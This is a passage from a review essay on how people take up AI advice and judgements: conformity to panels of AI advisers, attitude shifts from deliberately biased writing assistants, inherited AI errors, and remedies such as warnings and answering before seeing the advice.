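In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, read each AI's prediction and reasons, then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on 70 per cent of cases, while participants on their own were right on about 64 per cent. A language model turned each adviser's calculations into a written explanation.

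People relied on the advisers more when the advisers agreed with each other, but adding more advisers did not consistently increase reliance. The table shows how often participants gave up a first answer that differed from the majority's. For comparison, the second column shows how confident a person should still be in her first answer under Bayes' rule, if she was initially 64 per cent sure of it and the AIs judged independently.

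| Split in the panel | Confidence that should remain | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 3% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3 to 0 | 12% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 12% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2 to 1 | 43% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 43% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Under Bayes' rule, only the size of the majority's lead matters, because each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority. A panel that splits 4 to 1 is as good a guide as one that agrees 3 to 0. Yet on all three tasks, participants switched less often when there was a dissenter. They seem to have responded to the share of the panel that agreed rather than to the size of the majority's lead. The comparison is rough, because different people saw the panels of three and five, and the cases on which the AIs agreed differed between the panels.

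A dissenter might reduce social pressure by making it easier to disagree. But a dissenting AI also gave participants information, in the form of reasons for their own answer. So we can't tell from the switching rates alone whether agreement informed people or pressured them.

Participants' own ratings suggest that they followed the AIs more for information than because of pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at 1.1 to 1.6 on average, and their agreement that the AI was more intelligent than they were at 2.7 to 4.0. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether these ratings predicted switching in each of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Felt pressure did so in one and perceived intelligence in two. With 18 correlations, we would expect about one to be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence for either motive. Both motives appeared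 in participants' comments. One participant thought the majority "seemed more correct", while another wrote, "I felt I had to go along".

Tsuchiya and Baba then gave panels of three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. If people were responding to social pressure, this should have made them switch more, but it had no significant effect on any task. A photograph may not be enough to make people care what an AI thinks of them, but the panels had strongly influenced people even without photographs.

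Self-reports may understate both kinds of influence. Venerina and colleagues cite research by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. An AI can also influence people without giving an answer they could knowingly accept or reject, as when a writing assistant suggests biased phrases.

Trusting a unanimous panel was often sensible in this experiment. People who consulted three AIs made more accurate predictions about income and dating than those who consulted one. But on the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs agreed on a wrong one, compared with 60 per cent when one AI dissented.

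Agreement among AIs can also be much weaker evidence than agreement among people. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many AI agents that draw on the same data, so the number that agree may have nothing to do with how accurate they are. Suppose the person in the table consults five agents, all copies of one system that is right 70 per cent of the time. If she treats them as independent advisers, her confidence in her own answer will fall from 64 to 3 per cent. It should fall only to 43 per cent, because she has heard one opinion five times. She would make this mistake without feeling any pressure to agree, and answering in private would not correct it.

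## Do AI-suggested judgements persist after the AI is gone?

Judgements that people take over from an AI often survive for at least a few minutes after it has gone, even among people who noticed its mistakes. Few researchers have checked whether they last longer. The best evidence of a change lasting months comes from a favourable case, in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

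### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test whether biased autocomplete suggestions change what people think as well as what they write.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without its suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to hide the study's purpose.

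Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading a list of the arguments had a weaker effect. Learning the arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shift, although people may have read the list less closely than the suggestions, which appeared mid-sentence as they wrote.

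Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. This is surprising, because people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant most. But Williams-Ceci said, more vaguely, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could just mean that the average for the whole group included them.

The first experiment had not measured anyone's opinion beforehand, so in the second the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while people who wrote unaided did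 not.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people that the assistant was biased, either before or straight after they wrote. Neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped against misinformation. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, did find that warnings helped in a simulated medical task.

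Telling people afterwards that the assistant had argued for one side is only a mild test of source discrediting, because it doesn't tell them that the arguments were false. People who found an argument convincing could reasonably keep it, as long as they allowed for what the assistant had left out. But few would have seen a need to make that allowance, since most people in the experiments considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

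### The original experiment

The project began with an experiment that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues describe in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered to continue the text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

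In the survey that followed, 45 per cent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. These effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect on the essays was larger, about half a standard deviation, so some people wrote things they did not later endorse.

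Convenience explains part of that gap. The assistant had the largest effect on the essays of people who finished in under 160 seconds, and online workers have a reason to finish quickly. But it also affected the essays of people who took between four and six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words.

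Jakesch and colleagues doubted that normative influence was strong, because they had presented the assistant as a tool and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. They also doubted that informational influence fully explained the results. They reasoned that arguments should persuade people gradually, but the essays favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because the assistant could make suggestions from the start, and an opening line accepted from the assistant need not reflect the writer's opinion.

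Their other reason was that people were mostly unaware of the influence. Only 10 per cent of those whose views the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those it contradicted. But informational influence is easy to overlook too, as Pronin and colleagues' studies suggested.

These experiments all tested what happens when the pressure is removed, since people gave their opinions in a survey without the assistant's help. But the interval was short. Jakesch and colleagues' participants spent an average of about six minutes on the task, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects.

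### How writing could change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not establish why writing with the assistant changed people's attitudes, but they named three possible mechanisms. A woman who is mildly against standardised tests might accept a suggested sentence about how tests show which schools need help.

She might feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something she doesn't believe, and change her belief to match. Or she might feel no discomfort, because she had no settled view to contradict. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, so she would read her essay and conclude that she must be in favour of tests. A third possibility is biased scanning, in which writing the essay brings the arguments for testing to mind, and she thinks mostly of those when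 she answers the survey.

If dissonance causes the shift in opinion, the shift should be largest when the essay contradicts something people firmly believe. If self-perception causes it, it should appear mainly in people without firm beliefs. If biased scanning causes it, asking people to list opposing arguments before the survey should shrink it. Biased scanning is also the simplest explanation for any shift among people who accepted no suggestions, because it only requires them to have read and thought about the arguments. Dissonance and self-perception could still apply if these people put the assistant's ideas in their own words.

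The explanations also differ on how long the change should last. A view that depends on which arguments come to mind could fade as soon as the person starts thinking about something else. A view she has inferred from her own essay, or adopted to justify it, could last longer because she now regards it as hers. Retesting people after a week would help distinguish these possibilities.

Self-perception would also involve an error similar to failing to notice copying, because the writer treats the essay as evidence of what she sincerely thinks, although an AI supplied some of its sentences. If she then tells a friend that she favours testing, the friend will take this as her own considered opinion, with no way of knowing how much of it came from the AI.

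GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are much older than the models people were using by December 2026, and people can now ask an AI for a complete draft instead of accepting half a sentence at a time. A complete draft might change people's views less if the effect depends on composing the text oneself, or just as much if reading the arguments is enough.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes

Opinions about testing or social media have no correct answer, so those experiments can't show whether people go on making an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with correct answers. Participants looked at pictures of fictitious tissue samples, each containing 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest the rule was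 reversed. They practised until they could apply their rule.

Some participants also saw a recommendation above each picture. It supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it. Under the first rule, the recommendations were right except on samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. These samples were negative, but the "AI" always labelled them positive.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the recommendations got 2.21 of these ten samples wrong on average, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a phase in which people who had used the AI worked without it. The table shows how often participants got the misleading samples wrong.

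| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was present and by 13 points after it was removed, so a little under half of its effect remained. In the third, nearly all of the effect remained, even though participants were told on screen that the AI was now off. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had been getting 93 per cent of these samples right copied the AI's mistakes about as often as everyone else.

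This experiment tested the removal of pressure within a single session. The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, although Vicente and Matute write of an influence "in the long term". To explain the remaining errors, they suggested that people who had stopped examining the pictures may have needed time to start paying attention again, or that people may have learned a new rule from the AI.

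The design makes the second explanation plausible. Under the first rule, the AI called every sample positive if at least 40 per cent of its cells were dark, and negative if 30 per cent or fewer were. Its answers therefore fitted a consistent rule with the boundary in the wrong place, like those of the fake partner in Zhan and colleagues' experiment with dot patterns.

Someone who learned this boundary should also apply it to new samples that fall above it. Vicente and Matute tested this by adding five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells to the unaided phase. These samples had no correct answer, and the AI had never judged any like them. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five as the boundary predicts, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. Inattention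 alone would not produce this difference, because an inattentive person should guess either way.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. In both phases, error rates varied about twice as much as they would have if everyone had been equally likely to make an error. Some participants probably adopted the AI's boundary completely, while many others ignored it.

Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those who used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81 per cent of participants in the third. But people can know that a source is sometimes wrong without knowing which of its answers to discard. Participants who looked carefully could see counter-evidence throughout, because light cells outnumbered dark ones. Nobody pointed this out to them, so the experiments don't show whether the errors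 would have persisted after a single clear correction.

A boundary learned from an AI might last as long as the six weeks that Zhan and colleagues found, but nobody retested these participants later. Vicente and Matute (2026) also cite some evidence from medical practice, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

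### How a small bias grows

An AI may get its bias from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad than happy, but people called 53 per cent of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

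The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers had nothing to do with the faces, but 53 per cent of them happened to be "sad". A network trained to predict them would do best by always answering "sad", since it would be right 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random answers with that small bias. It classified every set as sad. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same bias, its bias stayed at three percentage points.

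New participants judged 150 sets of faces alone, then 300 more with a partner. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the partner's, and could then change theirs. They were split into four groups of 50. Some saw the network's answers and others saw answers from earlier human participants, and the experimenters misled two of the groups about the source. The table shows how often people's first answer was "sad", before they had seen the partner's answer to that set.

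| Partner's answers came from | Participants thought they came from | First 50 sets | Last 50 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant rise; average over all 300 was 51.5% | |

People who knowingly worked with the network therefore ended up with a much larger bias than the 3 points it had started from. They had learned from the network's earlier answers rather than copying its current one, which they hadn't yet seen.

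The AI label mattered most when people were deciding whether to change an answer. When the partner disagreed, people who thought it was an AI changed their answer about 32 per cent of the time, whether the partner's answers came from the network or from humans. People who thought it was a person did so 17 per cent of the time with the network's answers and 11 per cent with human ones. But the bias in people's first answers depended more on the partner's answers than on the label. So people may defer to an AI at the time because they trust it, but learn its bias mainly because its answers are so consistent.

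This experiment only partly tested what happens when pressure is removed, because the partner was always about to answer. Someone who disliked disagreement could have learned to predict the partner's answer and give it first. Glickman and Sharot's second experiment has the same limitation. 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were travelling to the right, before seeing a simple algorithm's estimate. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, and people who worked with it overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. Another algorithm was always correct, and working with it reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

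The third experiment removed the AI from the judgement task. A hundred people looked at photographs of six people at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the images it made. When participants repeated the task, they chose white men 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent. Another group looked at abstract patterns instead, and their choices did not change significantly.

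Participants may have taken the images as evidence of who works in finance, which would be a mistake because an image generator's output is not a sample of real managers. Or they may have guessed why the experimenters had shown them so many white men and then asked the same question again. Comparing them with the people who saw abstract patterns can't rule out this second explanation, because the patterns gave no hint of the experiment's purpose. Glickman and Sharot wrote that it is still unknown how long the bias lasts.

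This kind of influence can be useful. Participants who worked with the accurate algorithm also learned from it, and their own estimates improved.

### Not knowing what one would have thought

To undo an AI's influence, a person has to know what she would have thought without it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed each participant in an online experiment one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, stopping the trolley means pushing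 a large stranger off a bridge.

The advice changed people's judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, it determined which side the majority took. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser.

Krügel and colleagues then asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80 per cent said yes. The researchers used these replies to work out what each person thought they would have decided alone. If people could discount the advice correctly, these answers should have been the same whichever advice they had read. But people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were still much more likely to say they would have favoured it without the advice. Because the arguments were assigned at random, many people must have been wrong about what they would have decided alone.

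They were somewhat more willing to believe that others had been influenced. Only 67 per cent thought other participants would have judged the same without the advice. Pronin and colleagues found the same pattern for social influence in general.

The result comes from the 767 of 1,851 people who could identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. The others may have paid the advice less attention, so the effect on everyone who saw it could be smaller. Krügel and colleagues also asked people only to imagine that the advice had never existed. They didn't test source discrediting, for example by telling people that ChatGPT had given others the opposite advice.

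### When the AI supplies the counter-evidence

An AI can correct errors as well as introduce them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that when people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average. The AI answered each person's own reasons with facts, and the reduction was still there two months later.

That is a much longer interval than in any of the experiments with biased AI, but the two kinds of influence differ. People in the conspiracy experiments knew that the AI was arguing with them and what it was arguing about. It also gave them specific facts that they could remember or check afterwards. Like Anderson and colleagues' students, they still had reasons for their new view, and these were good reasons if the AI's facts were correct.

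Some of the change might have depended on people knowing they were talking to an AI. They may see an AI as impartial, or feel less embarrassed about admitting a mistake to it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though everyone was talking to GPT-4o. The 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after two rounds of conversation.

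Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the "expert". Giving the chatbot a more human style made no difference either. When people in the expert group later commented on the conversation, 45 per cent wrote as if they had been talking to a person and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who detected the AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts and evidence persuaded people, which would make this informational influence.

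A newer experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. People debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In a control group, it rose by less than a point. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would help, but people saw the labelled AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide.

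Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI and pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health. But a weakness of their comparison is that they excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those told that they were. If people who are quick to suspect a trick are also slower to accept an argument, excluding them from only one group would make the human label look more effective. The excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but none of these measures suspicion.

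Both experiments measured beliefs after the conversation but did not follow up later, so they don't show whether the label affects how long the change lasts. If people took in the same facts under either label, the label should make little difference. If the human label worked partly by making people want to agree, the extra change might fade sooner. Researchers could also use this design to test source discrediting by telling people in the human-label group that they had been talking to an AI, then asking about their beliefs again.

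In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried, over three rounds of conversation, to persuade people to give up economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when they had first heard that it was politically biased. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warning about bias had no such effect on people writing with autocomplete. One possible reason is that people in a debate know each argument comes from the other side and can decide how much to trust it, while someone writing an essay reads the suggestion as a possible end to her own sentence and may never think of it as someone else's argument.

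## What prevents or undoes unwanted adoption?

Informational and normative influence need different remedies. If someone knows better but goes along, keeping her answer private or giving her an ally should help by making it easier to disagree. Neither should do much for someone who believes the advice. She needs a better idea of how reliable its source is, a record of what she thought beforehand, or new evidence.

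### Making disagreement easier

Asch tested the effect of an ally by including one person in the group who answered correctly. Participants then gave the majority's wrong answer on about 9 per cent of critical trials, a quarter as often as against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards the ally and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

An ally who names the right line also gives the participant evidence about the answer, so his effect could be informational. To separate dissent from accuracy, Asch had some dissenters choose a wrong line that differed from the majority's. When the dissenter's line was even further from the right one than the majority's, participants' errors still fell to 9 per cent. He didn't support the correct answer, so participants probably benefited from not being the only one to disagree. However, he also showed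 them that people in the room could misjudge the lines, which gave them a reason to trust the majority less. A dissenter whose answer lay between the majority's and the correct one reduced the majority's effect by only about a third, perhaps because participants could settle on his compromise.

The partner's protection didn't always last. In one version, he answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 participants never yielded while they had his support. He then joined the majority, and participants' errors rose to about the level Asch had found with a unanimous majority. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean. Both changes left the participant alone, but a partner who switched sides also suggested that his earlier answers were wrong.

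A dissenting AI also helped people keep correct first answers in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, though the reasons it gave may have mattered more than relief from pressure.

Privacy can reduce unwanted adoption when people follow an AI because a manager expects it, but social pressure can also make people follow an AI less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compared workers whose reliance on AI was visible to a human-resources evaluator with workers whose reliance was hidden. Those whose reliance was visible used the AI's recommendations less, as if they had overruled 14 per cent of the ones they would otherwise have accepted. In a related experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants exposed to concerns about their image followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group and got 78.2 per cent of answers right, 2.7 points fewer.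 They knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, but when they rejected its advice, their own answers were right only about 25 per cent of the time. Privacy would have led these participants to adopt more of the AI's judgements and to be right more often.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is meant to change how much people trust a source. Vicente and Matute tested this in 2026 with the diagnosis task from their earlier research, where people kept making a scripted AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. This time, participants classified 60 tissue samples with the AI's recommendations and 25 without. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, and those ten all had the same mix of dark and light cells.

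In the first experiment, some students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third also included people who read the warning but never used the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified samples with the misleading mix. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

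| Experiment and group | Participants | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: told 20% of advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First: told 80% of advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First: told neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second: AI with warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second: AI without warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third: AI with warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third: AI without warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
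| Third: warning, no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had been warned carried fewer errors into the unaided phase, but the individual results are weaker than they look in the table. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. In the second, the warning had a significant effect across the whole task. In the third, people who used the AI made about as many errors with it whether or not they had read the warning, and the gap in the unaided phase (15 against 24 per cent) was not significant.

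Vicente and Matute concluded from the third experiment that the warning had reduced the carried-over bias, because unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the warned group's error rate was more than twice that of people who had never used the AI. This difference would have been significant as a single planned test, and lost significance only after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that warned people had fully recovered.

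The three experiments are more convincing together than separately. A rough pooling of their published averages suggests that stressing the error rate or giving a general warning reduced carried-over errors by about 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 17). The evidence that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy is weaker, since the groups told "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent correct" did not differ significantly.

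Bayes' rule shows why knowing the AI's error rate could be useful. Suppose someone is right about these samples 94 per cent of the time, and the AI contradicts her. If she assumes the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, her confidence in her own answer should fall to 14 per cent. If she learns that it is right only 80 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall only to 80 per cent, and she should keep her answer.

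The students who read nothing about accuracy copied the AI's mistakes most often, even though they later gave the best estimate of its error rate (22 per cent, when the true figure was 17). Warnings may therefore work more by making people look at each sample before agreeing becomes a habit than by correcting their estimates.

Warnings did no visible harm in the first experiment, where all the groups did equally well when the AI was right. This is a weak test, because people could classify those samples well without help. When people need help, a warning could make them reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

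Another option is to reword the advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

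### Why warnings may have failed writers

Warning people who wrote with a biased assistant did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Several differences from the diagnosis task might explain this, but nobody has tested them by varying one at a time.

One possible explanation is that the diagnosis task has a right answer that people can check. A warned participant can look at the cells again, but a warned writer has no similar way to check whether the death penalty is justified. Research on AI explanations offers some indirect support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. If this explanation is right, warnings should help writers more when the suggestions contain facts they can quickly look up.

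The AI's errors may also have been easier to see in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, where 93 per cent of warned participants and 82 per cent of the others said they had noticed errors. A biased writing assistant can mislead with only true sentences by leaving out the other side, so a warned writer may look for mistakes and find none. Adding some obviously false suggestions to the assistant's output would show whether visible errors make a warning more effective.

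A third possibility is that writing turns the assistant's argument into the writer's own. If so, a warning should work better for people who only read the suggestions than for those who use them in an essay. Testing this would require both groups to read equally carefully, since people may pay more attention to text they are about to use.

The contrast may also be smaller than it seems. The warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment barely reduced errors while the AI was on. They also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect advice despite being told that the AI could be wrong.

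### Answering before seeing the advice

Writing down an answer first reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and it could reduce conformity to AI advice for the same reasons. It also gives a person a chance to notice that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know.

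*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) directly tested a way to prevent unwanted adoption. Yan assigned 240 trainee teachers to answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation before answering, or to work without AI. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random.

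When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it chose both the plan and the reason favoured by experts 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Trainees who answered first also copied the misleading advice completely about half as often. When the advice was good, the two groups chose the experts' plan and reason 65.2 and 66.2 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant.

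On these averages, answering first raises accuracy by 16 points when the advice is bad and lowers it by 1 point when the advice is good, so it improves accuracy overall if more than about 6 per cent of the advice is bad. But Yan's results are also compatible with a loss of roughly 12 points, in which case more than 40 per cent of the advice would have to be bad for answering first to help. This uncertainty matters more with a better AI, because more of its advice is good.

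Yan tested the trainees again about two weeks later, without AI. Those who had answered first scored 47.2 per cent and those who had seen the advice first scored 40.8 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The test also used new scenarios, so it could not show whether trainees still held specific judgements they had taken from the AI.

An earlier experiment suggests that people can abandon a first answer once they see an AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change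 their answers, only 43.2 per cent were correct. Only ten of the 74 people in that group ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", so the wrong advice mostly left people unsure.

In the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1 per cent of people judged both correctly before seeing its assessment, and 63.2 per cent did so afterwards. This gap shows how much people had to gain from good advice. The lower figure was measured before they had seen any advice, so the gap is not evidence that answering first would have stopped them from using it.

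*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a trial of 70 doctors, some of whom consulted the AI before answering and some after. The AI was a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90 per cent, so holding on to a first answer was a disadvantage in this trial.

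The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI, which seems to have made its advice less independent. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, but in only 3 per cent of cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers. A person who wants an independent second opinion should therefore record her own answer where the AI can't see it.

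Another approach is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person's first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Participants were no more accurate overall than when they saw the advice alongside the photographs. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer 84 per cent of the time. But on about a quarter of the trials where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement that could prompt them to look again.

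These results suggest that people who have committed to an answer may reject good and bad advice alike. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* and found that people who disagreed with an AI rejected its wrong advice 80 per cent of the time but accepted its correct advice only 34 per cent of the time. Berger and colleagues also used the data to simulate a procedure in which one person and the AI judge separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice.

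The second person adds new evidence and has no earlier answer to defend. They sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right on 77 per cent of cases. The procedure needed a second person for 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

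In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), among people who used a language model and had enough time, those who got access to it only after working alone wrote the best essays. Under time pressure, people who had access from the start did better.

### Considering the opposite

Someone who adopted a view without first writing down her own answer can still look for the arguments she would have found if the advice had pointed the other way. Anderson and colleagues had suggested this as a remedy for beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is gone. In 1982, Anderson tested it by asking people to explain how the opposite of their new belief could be true, and found that less of the belief persisted.

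In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people with firm views on the death penalty studies that supported each side. They asked some participants to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had gone the other way. This made their assessments less one-sided, whereas telling people to be fair did not. The result suggests that the exercise helps people judge new evidence, but it doesn't show that the exercise weakens beliefs they already hold.

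Some evidence suggests that the method also works with AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier research in which making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced their reliance on bad advice, though the most effective methods also tended to frustrate them. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three methods of making people think harder did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on their judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were particularly ineffective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

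An AI can also supply the opposing arguments. In the essay experiment, people who had enough time and used the language model only after working alone wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had access to it, because they could use it to find viewpoints they had missed.

A person can't tell how much to change her mind just by considering the opposite, so the technique works better when she also has a record of what first changed it.

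### A worked case

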